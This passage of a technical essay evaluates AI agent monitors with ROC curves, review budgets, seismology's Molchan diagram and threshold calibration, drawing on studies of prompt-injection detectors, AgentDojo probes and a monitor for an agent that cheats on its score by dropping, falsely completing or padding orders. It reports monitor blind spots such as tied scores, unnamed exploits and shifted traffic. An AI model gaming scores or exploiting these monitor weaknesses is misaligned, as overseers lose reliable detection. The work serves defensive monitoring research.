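An operator could still stay within the limit by reviewing a random selection of the tied alarms. The straight line across a group of ties on a ROC curve represents this random selection, and AUROC includes all the area under it. But random selection can miss most harmful sessions when the budget is small. If 10% of harmless sessions share the top score and reviewers can handle only 0.2%, they must discard 49 of every 50 alarms with that score. Even if every harmful session also had the top score, they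 would catch only 2% of them.

Averaging several scores allows finer thresholds when the model's answers vary, but it can't help with a harmless transcript that gets a 10 every time. The benchmark averages five samples for most models, which gives its main monitors steps of 0.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only one whole-number score per message. For its intent-rating monitor, a threshold of 9 flagged 13.7% of harmless decomposition transcripts, while a threshold of 10 flagged none and caught 55% of the attacks. No threshold gave a false alarm rate between 0 and 13.7%.

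Pramod and colleagues suggest reporting the number of distinct scores alongside AUROC. Doing so also exposes broken monitors. When one model used up its output limit on reasoning before it reached a score, the number of distinct scores fell from 303 to 10, and AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.500.

### The choice of harmless cases

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, so the choice of harmless cases can move the whole curve. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had an agent match orders to delivery records. The agent saw a score equal to the share of orders in its submitted list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by dropping unfinished orders from the list or by marking them complete without evidence. An honest agent could also get an inflated score by recording wrong quantities. These honest failures are harder for a monitor to clear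 than honest successes because, as with cheating, the score exceeds the real progress.

The main test had 14 cheating runs, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. With one prompt, a small Llama monitor caught 4 of the cheating runs and flagged none of the honest failures. With another, it caught 13 but flagged 20 honest failures. Changing the prompt mostly moved the monitor along its trade-off between misses and false alarms. Given the same inputs as Llama had with the first prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a more capable model, caught 9 cheating runs and flagged 1 honest failure, which improved the trade-off itself. Its AUROC for separating cheating runs from honest failures with inflated scores was 0.80, but the 95% interval ran from 0.66 to 0.93.

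In a larger set of runs by a different agent, the monitor's apparent false-alarm rate depended on which runs the evaluator counted as harmless. Using the prompt that had caught 13, the Llama monitor flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes at the same threshold. Inflated scores can't explain the difference, since nearly all of these failures had scores below the agent's real progress. The monitor seems to have flagged ordinary work often, and slightly more often when the work went wrong.

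The curve also depends on which harmful cases are chosen. Gemini caught all ten scripted examples of the two known ways to cheat, but none of 25 examples of a third way, which its prompt didn't name. In these, the agent padded the list with extra orders. Kezendirane notes that Gemini usually described the padding correctly but still didn't classify it as manipulation. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, and a curve drawn from the known exploits wouldn't show it.

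Refusals are another difficult kind of harmless case. Pramod and colleagues cut harmful decomposition transcripts just before the first harmful step and had the agent refuse instead. When these refusals served as the harmless cases, the AUROC of the monitor that rates actions over the whole conversation fell from 0.95 to 0.83. At a threshold that flags at most 10% of ordinary harmless transcripts, the monitor flagged 47% of the refusals. Whether these are false alarms depends on the monitor's purpose. An operator looking for malicious users would want to see them, while one who wants to stop harmful actions would waste reviews on them.

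A detector with a very good F1 on a general test set can still raise many false alarms on harmless inputs that resemble attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) retrained prompt-injection detectors with varying numbers of difficult harmless examples. No version achieved both an F1 of at least 0.95 on the main test and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on attack-like harmless inputs.

It makes sense to report false-alarm rates separately for ordinary traffic and look-alikes, as Kramár and colleagues do by keeping harmless cybersecurity questions apart from general traffic. The operator can then weight each rate by its share of harmless traffic in practice. A monitor that flags 0.1% of routine sessions and 5% of look-alikes has an overall false-alarm rate below 0.2% only if look-alikes make up less than about 2% of harmless traffic.

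### The case for ROC metrics

A ROC curve doesn't depend on the base rate, because it plots the share of harmful sessions flagged against the share of harmless sessions flagged. Adding ten times as many harmless sessions of the same sort doesn't change the curve. Richardson and colleagues simulated datasets of 10,000 cases, with positives making up 1%, 10% or 50%. For a given classifier, AUROC stayed constant, while the area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically.

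ROC points don't depend on the base rate, which is a strong reason to publish them. An operator can combine a published false-alarm rate and catch rate with the base rate of their own traffic to calculate precision, the share of alarms that will be real. An F1 score alone isn't enough for this calculation. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate either, so it is suitable for comparing detectors on models that make mistakes at different rates. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses it for this reason.

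AUROC is also useful in small studies. Kezendirane's 14 cheating runs and 29 honest failures with inflated scores form 406 pairs, all of which contribute to the area, whereas a 1% false-alarm rate on 29 runs would be less than a third of a run. AUROC also suits early development, when nobody knows the threshold or the budget and there may be no reason to value one part of the ranking over another.

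But the curve stays fixed only if the mix of sessions within each kind stays the same, and the honest failures and refusals show how easily a different mix can move it. A review budget also limits all alarms, not only false ones, because reviewers have to check the real ones too. In earlier research on AI control, which studies how to use agents that may be working against their operators, reviewers could audit 2% of all runs, including harmful ones. Pramod and colleagues treat this as a 2% limit on harmless runs because misuse is rare. That approximation is good for the example traffic but poor for the coding sessions, where the base rate is 1.9%.

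## Scoring with the Molchan diagram

Seismologists score predictions by the miss rate and the alarm fraction τ because a false-alarm rate has no natural denominator, not because of a review budget. They can count the hours spent under alarm, but not the occasions on which an earthquake failed to happen. Molchan (1990), in *Strategies in the Prediction of Strong Earthquakes*, treated prediction as a decision whose losses depend on the share of earthquakes missed and the share of time under alarm. Molchan and Kagan (1992), in *Earthquake Prediction and its Optimization*, pointed out that geophysicists can then find out which pairs of errors are achievable and leave the choice among them to the people who bear the losses. The plot of one error against the other is now called the error diagram or Molchan diagram.

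### Building the diagram

*Earthquake Prediction as a Decision-making Problem* (Molchan, 1997) divides time into short intervals. At the start of each interval, the predictor decides from the data so far whether to declare an alarm. Over a long run, τ is the fraction of intervals under alarm, and the miss rate *n* is the fraction of earthquakes that struck outside an alarm. Each predictor is a point in a square with τ on the horizontal axis and *n* on the vertical axis, and the ideal is the bottom left corner.

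A predictor can reach two other corners without any data. One that never declares an alarm sits at the top left (τ = 0, *n* = 1), and one that keeps the alarm on permanently sits at the bottom right (τ = 1, *n* = 0). Molchan calls them the optimist and the pessimist. A predictor that tosses a coin and declares an alarm with probability *p* has τ = *p*. It catches a share *p* of the earthquakes, because the coin is unrelated to them, so *n* = 1 − *p*. Random alarms therefore lie on the diagonal *n* + τ = 1. A predictor above the diagonal does worse than chance, and reversing all its decisions would move it below the diagonal.

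Choosing at random between two predictors can give any point on the straight line between them, depending on the odds. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, whose lower edge is a curve that bows towards the ideal corner. Better data move the curve closer to that corner.

The predictors on this edge declare an alarm whenever the conditional risk, the expected rate of earthquakes given the data so far, is above a fixed threshold. Otherwise, some interval under alarm would have a lower risk than some interval outside, and swapping the two would reduce the expected misses without changing τ. When losses are proportional to misses and alarm time, the threshold is the loss from a unit of alarm time divided by the loss from a miss. The proof assumes that the statistics of the process don't drift over time, which is a strong assumption for agents whose models and users keep changing.

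A monitor's suspicion score can be a number from 1 to 10 rather than a probability, because any score that ranks sessions by their true risk gives the same curve. In *Earthquake Prediction*, Molchan and Keilis-Borok (2008) use this rule to identify scores that don't rank cases by true risk. One seismologist tried declaring alarms both when a model's predicted rate was very high and when it was very low, because unusual quiet had preceded some large earthquakes. Molchan and Keilis-Borok argue that if two thresholds work better than one, the model's rate can't be the true risk of a large earthquake.

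They also warn that a good model of ordinary activity may not predict rare events. Large earthquakes contribute so little to the fit that a model can describe everyday tremors very well and still score near the diagonal. The same warning applies to agent monitors that learn what normal work looks like and flag departures from it.

The slope of the curve also gives the risk of the last sessions added, relative to the average session. Monitor B from the running example catches 12 of the day's 20 harmful episodes with 212 alarms. To catch three more, it needs about 4,800 more alarms. About one in 1,600 of those added sessions is harmful, only three times the rate among sessions picked at random. An operator deciding whether to hire more reviewers needs this rate, which can't be read from the average over all alarms.

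### Probability gain and the logarithmic axis

The probability gain is the share caught divided by the alarm fraction, (1 − *n*)/τ. Random alarms have a gain of 1. At a false-alarm rate of 0.2%, the two example monitors compare as follows.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes caught | 6 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Sessions flagged | 206 | 212 |
| Alarm fraction τ | 0.00206 | 0.00212 |
| Miss rate *n* | 70% | 40% |
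| Probability gain | 146 | 283 |

A reviewer working through B's alarms finds harm 283 times as often as one who opens sessions at random.

On an ordinary plot with a horizontal axis 10 centimetres long, these two points are nearly invisible. Both lie about 0.2 millimetres from the left end, and the rest of the plot covers alarm fractions that no review team could handle. A logarithmic axis from one session a day (τ = 0.00001) to all of them gives each factor of ten the same width. Both points then lie almost halfway along, and the crossing of the two curves, at about 3,400 alarms a day, is easy to see, but the line for random alarms is no longer straight. It runs along the top of the plot, still at a 99% miss rate when τ is 1%, and drops steeply near the right-hand end. The silent monitor can't be shown, because a logarithmic axis has no zero.

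Seismologists work with much larger alarm fractions and smaller gains. Helmstetter and Sornette report in *Predictability in the ETAS Model of Interacting Triggered Seismicity* that M8, a long-running Russian prediction algorithm, usually has a gain of 3 to 10. In earthquake records simulated from a known model, they caught 21% of the large earthquakes with alarms on 1% of the time, a gain of 21. The gain fell quickly when they tried to catch more.

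A monitor with a gain of 283 isn't necessarily better than an earthquake predictor with a gain of 5, because the maximum possible gain depends on τ and the base rate. The gain can't exceed 1/τ, since the catch rate can't exceed 1, so an alarm that is on a third of the time can't have a gain above 3. The gain also can't exceed one divided by the base rate, which is 5,000 on the example traffic and 2 on an evenly split test set. Once the budget fixes τ, the gain contains the same information as the miss rate.

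Choosing a threshold by its gain is a mistake because the gain along a convex curve is highest at the left end, where the operator raises almost no alarms. Molchan makes this objection in the 1997 paper, where the optimist who never declares an alarm ranks as the most effective predictor.

The gain is also very unstable at the left end of the diagram. Mohammadigheymasi, Mousavi and Pombo (2026), in *ANADEF*, mapped earthquake risk in the Zagros mountains of Iran on a grid of 18,000 cells. At one setting, the alarm covered about eight cells and caught one of 15 earthquakes, for a gain of about 152. If that earthquake had struck outside those cells, the gain would have been zero. They rejected gain for choosing thresholds and instead used the share caught minus the alarm fraction, 1 − *n* − τ.

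That difference is steadier, but maximizing it can exceed the review budget. Of B's three tabulated thresholds, it is largest at the one with a 5% false-alarm rate, where reviewers would face about 5,000 alarms a day. Subtracting τ directly gives reviewing another 1% of traffic the same weight as missing another 1% of the harm. An operator who can read 210 sessions a day would do better to compare the miss rates at τ = 0.0021 on the diagram.

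### The area, and what ties it to the ROC curve

Zechar and Jordan (2008), in *Testing Alarm-Based Earthquake Predictions*, summarise the diagram with the area skill score, which is the area above the curve. This equals the share caught, averaged over all alarm fractions. A perfect predictor scores 1, a perfectly wrong one 0, and random alarms 0.5 on average. Some later papers double the area and subtract 1, so that random alarms average 0. Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues do this, so their best score of 0.69 would be about 0.85 on the original scale.

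For monitors that flag separate units such as sessions, a little algebra connects all this to the ROC curve. As before, *b* is the base rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. Flagged sessions are either harmful ones the monitor caught or harmless ones it flagged by mistake, so

τ = *b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*f*.

Precision is the harmful part of this sum divided by the whole, *b*(1 − *n*)/τ. Dividing by *b* gives the probability gain:

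gain = precision / *b*.

For B, 5.66% divided by 0.02% is 283, as in the table.

To get the area, write *h* for the share caught, 1 − *n*. A small step along the curve changes the alarm fraction by dτ = *b* d*h* + (1 − *b*) d*f*. The area skill score is the integral of *h* over τ, which splits into two parts. The integral of *h* d*h* from 0 to 1 is one half, and the integral of *h* d*f* is the area under the ROC curve. Therefore

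area skill score = *b*/2 + (1 − *b*) × AUROC.

On the example traffic, *b* is 0.0002, and the two areas differ by less than 0.0001 for each monitor. A scores 0.967 and B scores 0.893 on either measure. Even when harm is common, the area skill score increases linearly with AUROC, so the two measures rank monitors in the same order on any given traffic. A still scores higher than B, although it catches half as many episodes within the budget.

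So when harm is rare and counted by session, the improvement comes from reading the curve at the alarm budget, which an operator can do on either a ROC plot or a Molchan diagram. Switching to the Molchan diagram doesn't help if the operator still compares areas under the curves.

When the base rate *b* is high, the area skill score is the worse of the two for comparing results across datasets. Its maximum is 1 − *b*/2, because even a perfect monitor must flag the harmful sessions. On an evenly split test set, a perfect monitor scores 0.75, A scores 0.73 and B scores 0.70.

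Molchan and Keilis-Borok reach the same equivalence in continuous time, where an earthquake is a point. As the intervals shrink, the share of them that contain an earthquake goes to zero, and with *b* = 0 the formula above reduces to τ = *f*. The Molchan curve is then the ROC curve turned upside down. Molchan and Keilis-Borok add that the equivalence requires losses to depend only on *n* and τ, which isn't always the case when alarms persist.

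### Alarms that last and episodes that spread

Piton de la Fournaise, a volcano on the island of Réunion, erupted 15 times between 1988 and 2001. Grasso and Zaliapin, in *Predictability of Volcano Eruption*, tested a simple warning rule on data from those years. They counted the small earthquakes under the volcano over the previous five days and declared an alarm when the count passed a threshold. The alarm stayed on for five days or until an eruption. Raising the threshold from 1 to 100 earthquakes traced a curve on the error diagram. At one point on the curve, the alarms covered 20% of the time and caught 65% of the eruptions, for a gain of just over 3.

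More than 90% of those alarms were false. This is to be expected, because 20% of 13 years is about 190 five-day alarms, and at most 15 of them could have ended in an eruption. Drawing a ROC curve would require choosing how long one quiet occasion lasts, such as an hour, a day or five days. The error diagram doesn't need that choice because it measures the time under alarm.

Researchers who study epileptic seizures have settled on the same two measures. For devices meant to warn patients before a seizure starts, they report the share of seizures that occurred during a warning and the share of time the patient spent under warning. They then compare the device with a random one that warns for the same total time. Total time matters because a patient who is not allowed to drive or swim during a warning is restricted for as long as it lasts, even if there are few separate warnings.

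An agent that runs for weeks without natural sessions presents the same problem. Suppose it runs for 1,000 hours, and each alarm puts a person on watch for two hours. Thirty separate alarms take up 60 hours, so τ is 6%. If five harmful episodes began in that time and three of them began during a watch, the miss rate is 40% and the gain is 10. If the operator keeps the same alarms but extends each watch to four hours, τ doubles to 12%. If the longer watches caught a fourth episode, the gain would fall to 6.7, and catching that episode would have taken 60 more hours of attention.

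When harmful episodes are long, the diagonal may no longer represent random alarms. An earthquake is very brief compared with these alarms, so a random alarm has one chance to catch it. A harmful episode of 50 actions gives a monitor 50 chances, so a monitor that flags actions at random would lie well below the diagonal if τ were counted in actions.

The operator can repair the comparison in two ways. One is to replace the diagonal with the actual miss rate of random flags, which is (1 − τ)^*L* for episodes of *L* actions if the flags are independent. The other is to count an episode as caught only if an alarm was on at its onset, as in the example of the watches above. The onset is a single moment, so random alarms return to the diagonal. But an episode then counts as missed if the alarm is raised just after the onset, even though that may still be in time to prevent the harm.

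The alarm fraction also ignores how often alarms start and stop. One ten-hour alarm and sixty ten-minute alarms have the same τ, but the sixty would disrupt a reviewer's day much more. Molchan and Keilis-Borok note that when each switch carries a penalty, the simple threshold rule is no longer optimal. The best decision then depends on whether the alarm will probably need to be on or off next, so a monitor may do better to keep an alarm on through a brief lull than to cancel it and raise it again.

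### Weighting the alarm time

Earthquake predictions also have to say where, and alarms in different places are hardly equivalent. Molchan (2008), in *Space-Time Earthquake Prediction*, divides the map into regions, each with its own alarm fraction τ*ᵢ*, and combines them into a weighted average:

τ*w* = *w*₁τ₁ + *w*₂τ₂ + … , with weights that sum to 1.

The weights can be proportional to each region's area, its population, or the number of earthquakes normally expected there. Weighting by area can make a strategy look skillful when it isn't. Because most large earthquakes occur in narrow belts, a permanent alarm over those belts then has a tiny alarm fraction and a very low miss rate, although it uses only the knowledge that earthquakes happen where they have happened before. Molchan shows that all such uninformative strategies fall on the diagonal only if each region's weight is its share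 of the expected earthquakes. With any other weights, the distance from the diagonal does not measure predictive power.

The same thing can easily happen with agents. Suppose 5% of the example sessions have access to production passwords, and 16 of the day's 20 harmful episodes occur in them. A rule that flags all 5,000 of these sessions, without reading any, has an alarm fraction of 5% and a miss rate of 20%. Random alarms at that level would miss 95%. Weighting each group by its share of the episodes, 0.8 for the sessions with passwords and 0.2 for the rest, raises the rule's alarm fraction to 0.8. Its miss rate is still 0.2, so it is exactly on the diagonal.

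If all 212 of monitor B's alarms fall among the sessions with passwords, its weighted alarm fraction is 3.4% and its gain drops from 283 to about 18. The other factor of 16 comes from knowing which sessions have passwords. A team deciding whether the monitor is worth its running costs should use the gain of 18, because it can get the factor of 16 without the monitor.

Setting these weights requires knowing where to expect harm, which is difficult because harm is rare. Some seismologists weight by area instead because expected earthquake rates are hard to estimate, but Molchan calls this justification illusory, since without the rates nobody can tell where uninformative strategies lie on the diagram. Seismologists often estimate the rates from smaller, more frequent earthquakes. For agents, minor oversteps might stand in for serious ones if both occur in the same kinds of work, but that is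 a guess an operator would have to check.

To manage workload rather than measure skill, it makes sense to weight each session by its reading time. Molchan's optimal rule then raises an alarm wherever risk divided by reading time passes a threshold. Reviewers should read a session with a 1% risk that takes five minutes before one with a 2% risk that takes 30, because the first yields three times as much expected harm found per minute.

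Even with good weights, a two-dimensional diagram of *n* against τ*w* loses information, because it combines the alarm fractions of all regions into one number. This treats alarm time saved in one region as if it could be used in another. Suppose an operator has one team that can review only financial work and another that can review only code. Even if each team makes the best use of its own budget, their combined point can lie above the best curve on the pooled diagram, since that curve describes what would be possible if financial reviewers could take over code reviews whenever code was riskier. Molchan proves that for any optimal strategy, some set of weights puts it on the best curve for those weights, but no single set does so for all optimal strategies. For teams like these, it is simpler to use two separate diagrams.

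### Beating chance, then beating a simple rule

With few episodes, a point below the diagonal may be luck. For a single threshold fixed in advance, Zechar and Jordan use the binomial distribution. If alarms covered 5% of traffic at random, each of 20 independent episodes would have a 5% chance of being caught, and the expected catch would be one. The probability of catching four or more is

1 − Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(20−*k*), summed over *k* = 0 to 3,

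which is about 0.016. Four catches would therefore be fairly good evidence that the monitor does better than chance.

The calculation does not hold if someone tried many thresholds and reported the best. Molchan (2008) gives a test for that case that uses the largest value of 1 − *n* − τ anywhere on the curve. With independent episodes and random alarms, this value follows the distribution of the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For 20 episodes, it must exceed about 0.26 to be significant at the 5% level. Four catches at τ = 5% give a value of only 0.15, and random scores produce a best value at least that large more than a third of the time, so this result is convincing only if the threshold was chosen in advance.

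Episodes also have to be independent. If one attacker is behind ten of the twenty, those ten count for much less than ten separate observations.

*The Area Skill Score Statistic for Evaluating Earthquake Predictability Experiments* (Zechar and Jordan, 2010) derives the distribution of the area for predictors without skill and shows that a normal curve approximates it. With 20 episodes, random scores have a mean area of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.065, so an area above roughly 0.61 is significant. Both example monitors pass this test easily, so it doesn't help choose between them.

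A monitor with a small alarm fraction can beat chance by catching very few episodes. Monitor B flags 0.212% of sessions. Random alarms at that rate would catch at least one of 20 episodes only about 4% of the time, so a monitor that caught just one of the 20 would beat chance at the usual 5% significance level.

Simple rules are more demanding baselines, as an example from earthquake research shows. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network with 13,000 parameters, published in *Nature*, that forecast where aftershocks would strike. Two other researchers matched its results with a two-parameter regression. Of the 141 papers on forecasting earthquakes with AI that the review surveyed, only 66.9% compared their model with any baseline, and most of those baselines were other machine-learning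 methods or simple random models.

One way to compare forecasts with a simple rule is to measure alarms by the rule's own forecasts, which puts the rule on the diagonal. *Earthquake forecasts for the CSEP Japan experiment based on the RI algorithm* includes a diagram of this kind. In it, two forecasting methods, one of them little more than a map of past earthquakes, do significantly better than the reference hazard model when the miss rate is below 50%.

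Mohammadigheymasi and colleagues tested whether a complicated signal adds anything to a simple one. Their simple rule declared alarms wherever earthquakes had been frequent, and it scored 0.61 on the scale where chance is 0. Adding a map of underground stress, inferred from the ratio of small to large earthquakes, raised the score to 0.69. At its best threshold, the combined rule caught 51 of 55 earthquakes with alarms over 28% of the area, while the simple rule needed 34% to catch about as many.

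But the combined rule had an extra threshold, which they had tuned on the same 55 earthquakes. To allow for this, they scrambled the stress map 1,000 times and retuned the threshold each time. Only 1.2% of the scrambled maps did as well as the real one when they shuffled the map cell by cell, but 5.7% did when they slid the whole map sideways, which preserves its smooth patches. The second test is fairer because real neighbouring cells resemble each other, and under that test the stress map's contribution is unproven.

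An operator could test an agent monitor the same way. The simple rule might be to flag the longest sessions, or those with access to passwords. The operator would shuffle the monitor's scores among sessions of the same kind, retune the threshold, and count how often the shuffled scores catch as many episodes as the originals. Since one customer's sessions tend to look alike, the operator should move scores between customers in blocks.

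### An agent monitor that barely beats flagging everything

Nobody appears to have published a Molchan diagram for an agent monitor, but some studies report enough data to draw one. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is worth doing. The paper turns records of agent runs into small state machines, in which each state is a kind of action and the arrows show which actions can follow which. A monitor tracks the agent's path through the machine and raises an alarm when the agent keeps returning to the same few states. The alarm is meant to identify runs that will fail at their task, which is a broader target than harm.

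On runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, the monitor had an F1 score of 0.904, with 85.9% precision and 95.5% of failures caught. Cho and colleagues point out that flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed. They also report that the monitor's lift, another name for probability gain, was 1.02.

The conversion formulas imply that the monitor must have flagged about 94% of all runs, including about 84% of the successful ones, to catch 95.5% of failures at that precision. Cho and colleagues also report precision and the share of failures caught for stricter thresholds on a single measure of how much the agent goes in circles. The table gives the position of all five settings on the diagram, along with the miss rates of random alarms and of a perfect monitor at the same alarm fraction.

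| Alarm rule | Alarm fraction | Miss rate | Random alarms miss | Perfect monitor misses | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules together | 93.7% | 4.5% | 6.3% | 0% | 1.02 |
| Circling above 0.750 | 83.1% | 14.8% | 16.9% | 1.4% | 1.02 |
| Circling above 0.842 | 60.8% | 34.7% | 39.2% | 27.8% | 1.07 |
| Circling above 0.917 | 34.3% | 61.1% | 65.7% | 59.3% | 1.13 |
| Circling above 0.957 | 9.5% | 88.7% | 90.5% | 88.7% | 1.19 |

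The setting with the best F1 score is barely better than chance. At the strictest setting, every alarm was correct, so no monitor could have caught more failures with that many alarms. This monitor would work well for an operator with time to check one run in ten, but the F1 score doesn't show that. The gains all look small because failures are so common here that even a perfect monitor can't exceed a gain of 1.19.

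On other datasets the monitor's gain was 1.27 for an airline-booking agent, 0.95 for a retail agent and 1.00 for a second set of coding runs. On those coding runs it caught every failure by flagging essentially every run. The state machines reproduce at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs, but how well a run fits its machine does not predict failure (AUROC of about 0.50), much as Molchan and Keilis-Borok would have expected of a model fitted to ordinary activity.

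## Setting a threshold that keeps to the budget

An operator has to turn a point on these curves into a threshold before the traffic arrives. The threshold is set using past sessions, and a threshold that flagged 0.2% of those may flag 0.4% of next week's. In the running example, reviewers would then face about 400 false alarms a day when they can read only 210 sessions. Calibration means choosing the threshold on separate data so that a specified error rate stays within its limit.

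### Choosing a threshold by rank

The operator first sets aside harmless sessions that were not used to build the monitor. The monitor scores every action in them, and the operator records the highest score in each session. Using the highest score accounts for how false alarms compound over a session, however the actions' scores depend on one another. The operator then ranks the sessions by these scores, takes the score at a certain rank as the threshold, and from then on flags only sessions that score above it. The operator then freezes the threshold and tests it once on fresh sessions. Adjusting it after seeing the result would turn the test data into calibration data and leave no unused data for testing the new threshold.

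With 10,000 harmless sessions and a limit of 0.2%, setting the threshold at the 21st highest score would give a true false-alarm rate above the limit for more than half of all such samples, even though only 20 sessions (0.2%) in the sample exceed it. A sample can easily contain too few high-scoring sessions, which makes the threshold too low.

A bound from order statistics, the theory of ranked samples, gives a safer rank. Consider the 0.2% of all harmless traffic that scores highest. The score at rank *r* is too low only if fewer than *r* of the held-out sessions came from that top 0.2%. The number that did follows a binomial distribution, so for *m* independent held-out sessions and a limit α,

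chance that the threshold is too low = Σ C(*m*, *k*) α^*k* (1 − α)^(*m*−*k*), summed over *k* = 0 to *r* − 1.

The operator chooses the largest *r* that keeps this chance at or below δ, usually 5%. For the 10,000 sessions, that is the 13th highest score.

The strictest threshold the data can offer is the highest score of all, with *r* = 1. The sum then has one term, (1 − α)^*m*, which is the chance that no held-out session came from the top share α. Requiring this to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives the smallest usable sample:

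*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

When δ is 5%, the operator needs 29 independent harmless units for a 10% limit, 59 for a 5% limit and 1,497 for a 0.2% limit, which is roughly three divided by the limit in each case. With fewer units, even the highest score might be too low a threshold, so the procedure sets an infinite threshold and the monitor never raises an alarm.

With a sample of the minimum size, the threshold has to be so cautious that much of the budget goes unused. The table shows the average number of false alarms a day in the example, where the limit is 200.

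| Held-out harmless sessions | Rank of the threshold | Average false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,497 | Highest | 67 |
| 10,000 | 13th highest | 130 |
| 100,000 | 177th highest | 177 |

Reviewers have to confirm that the held-out sessions are harmless, but they needn't read them all. The threshold depends only on the highest scores, so they can read from the highest score down and discard harmful sessions until they have found *r* harmless ones. If they mistake a harmful session near the top for a harmless one, the threshold ends up too high, which keeps false alarms within the limit but misses more harmful sessions.

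An operator who limits the alarm fraction does not need labels and can apply the same calculation to a random sample of all sessions. Either way, the limit applies to a long-run rate. If false alarms average 200 a day, the count would exceed 220 by chance about one day in 13, so reviewers need some spare capacity.

### Four settings, three ways to fall short

Gao used this procedure, with 95% confidence, to test probes in four settings. In the first two, the probes were used to detect high-stakes requests (the Models Under Pressure data) and to predict whether a Llama model would refuse a request (the LASR data). The other two involved agents. On AgentDojo, the probes predicted whether an agent would follow a prompt injection, and on ST-WebAgentBench, whether an agent using customer-management software would fail its task. The table gives results for monitors that combined activations with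 the visible text. "Harmless" here means lacking whatever the monitor was meant to detect.

| Setting | Harmless calibration units | AUROC | False alarms and share caught, 5% limit | False alarms and share caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7%, 64% | 2.3%, 74% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4%, 72% | 9.1%, 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.799 | 0%, 3% | 20.0%, 58% |
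| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold |

Gao had decided beforehand that a usable monitor should catch at least 80% at both limits. None did, but they failed for different reasons, which require different remedies.

ST-WebAgentBench had too little calibration data for a 10% limit, which requires at least 29 harmless units. It has only 23, counting each task template as one unit. The benchmark yields thousands of scored actions, but scoring more from the same templates wouldn't help because they aren't independent. With too few units, the threshold is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention, because zero false alarms could look like an excellent result in a table.

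A shortage of data also hurt the monitor on Models Under Pressure. With only 69 harmless requests, the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest score among them. The threshold for the 10% limit flagged only 2.3% of harmless test requests, well under 5%, and caught 74%, compared with 64% for the 5% threshold. At least ten points of the shortfall at the 5% limit therefore came from setting the threshold cautiously because the sample was small, and more harmless requests would probably recover them.

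On LASR, the main problem was that the activation probe's highest scores didn't separate the requests Llama refused from ordinary ones well enough, which a better threshold can't fix. The probe caught 72% at the 5% limit, and dropping the safety margin for sampling error would have raised this only to 75%. Training the probe differently might help. When Gao trained one to rank well at false-alarm rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but the share caught at the 10% limit rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. A version aimed at the 5% limit caught only 57%, so this isn't yet a reliable remedy.

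The most striking result came from AgentDojo, where a probe that averaged activations over the whole prompt had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at the 5% limit. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC describes single attempts at a task, while each case groups ten attempts, so a harmless case had up to ten chances to push the threshold up. Zero out of 38 is also compatible with a true catch rate of several percent. But the study's main activation probe, which read only the end of the prompt, also caught few of the harmful cases (2 of 38).

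The monitors exceeded the 10% false-alarm limit on AgentDojo because the traffic changed. Calibration gave 95% confidence that the activation probe's false-alarm rate was below 8.9%, but the probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases (18.7%). The combined monitor flagged 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the probe would have had only a 0.2% chance of flagging 14 or more. Both sets used the same agent and kind of attack but different user tasks. A text-only monitor also flagged 20.0%, so the problem wasn't limited to activations.

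A monitor that stays within an overall limit can also flag some kinds of harmless work much more often than others. At the 5% limit, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of harmless AgentDojo cases overall but 14% of those involving the messaging program Slack. To guarantee the limit for each kind of work, an operator has to calibrate a separate threshold for each, and each calibration needs its own minimum number of harmless units.

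### Monitors that never raised an alarm

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained monitors to predict from an agent's steps so far whether it was about to fail its task. It set the monitors' thresholds on successful runs, with a false-alarm limit of 10%. Averaged over several definitions of "about to", the monitors caught 56% of failed runs on WebArena's web-browsing tasks and 93% on τ²-Bench's customer-service tasks.

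When the monitors had to predict failure within three steps, they caught 51% of failed runs on WebArena and 99.7% on τ²-Bench, even though their ranking quality, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, was higher on WebArena (0.84 versus 0.70). The areas aren't strictly comparable, because 30% of the scored moments on WebArena counted as positive and only 9% on τ²-Bench.

False alarms exceeded 10% on the test data for 41 of the 72 trained monitors, including all 18 on τ²-Bench, where the averages were between 10.8% and 13.1%. That looks like another case of changed traffic, but chance could explain it. Huang and colleagues used a weaker rule, which keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit only on average over possible calibration samples. If *k* of *n* held-out harmless units score above the threshold, the rule requires

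(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Under this rule, many individual thresholds will exceed the limit. The 18 monitors shared the same calibration and test runs, so they count as far fewer than 18 separate failures. With 718 successful runs in each set, an overshoot of three percentage points is about two standard deviations.

For a 0.2% limit, the weaker rule needs only 499 harmless sessions to set a threshold, instead of 1,497. But about 37% of samples of 499 sessions would give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 0.2%.

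Huang and colleagues also built monitors as small state machines, with one risk score per state. Of the 48 they trained directly, 25, including all 12 on WebArena, raised no alarms on the test runs because of tied scores. On WebArena, the rule allowed at most 12 of the 136 successful calibration runs to score above the threshold. In another group of state machines, derived from their main monitors, between 15 and 62 of those runs reached the riskiest state and so tied for the highest score. The threshold therefore had to be higher than any score the machine could give.

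These silent machines still had 90% to 97% of the main monitors' area under the precision-recall curve. Adding states can solve the problem. On SkillsBench, a set of coding tasks, it reduced the number of silent machines from 13 of 24 to 1, while the area changed by less than 0.03.

### One threshold or accumulated evidence

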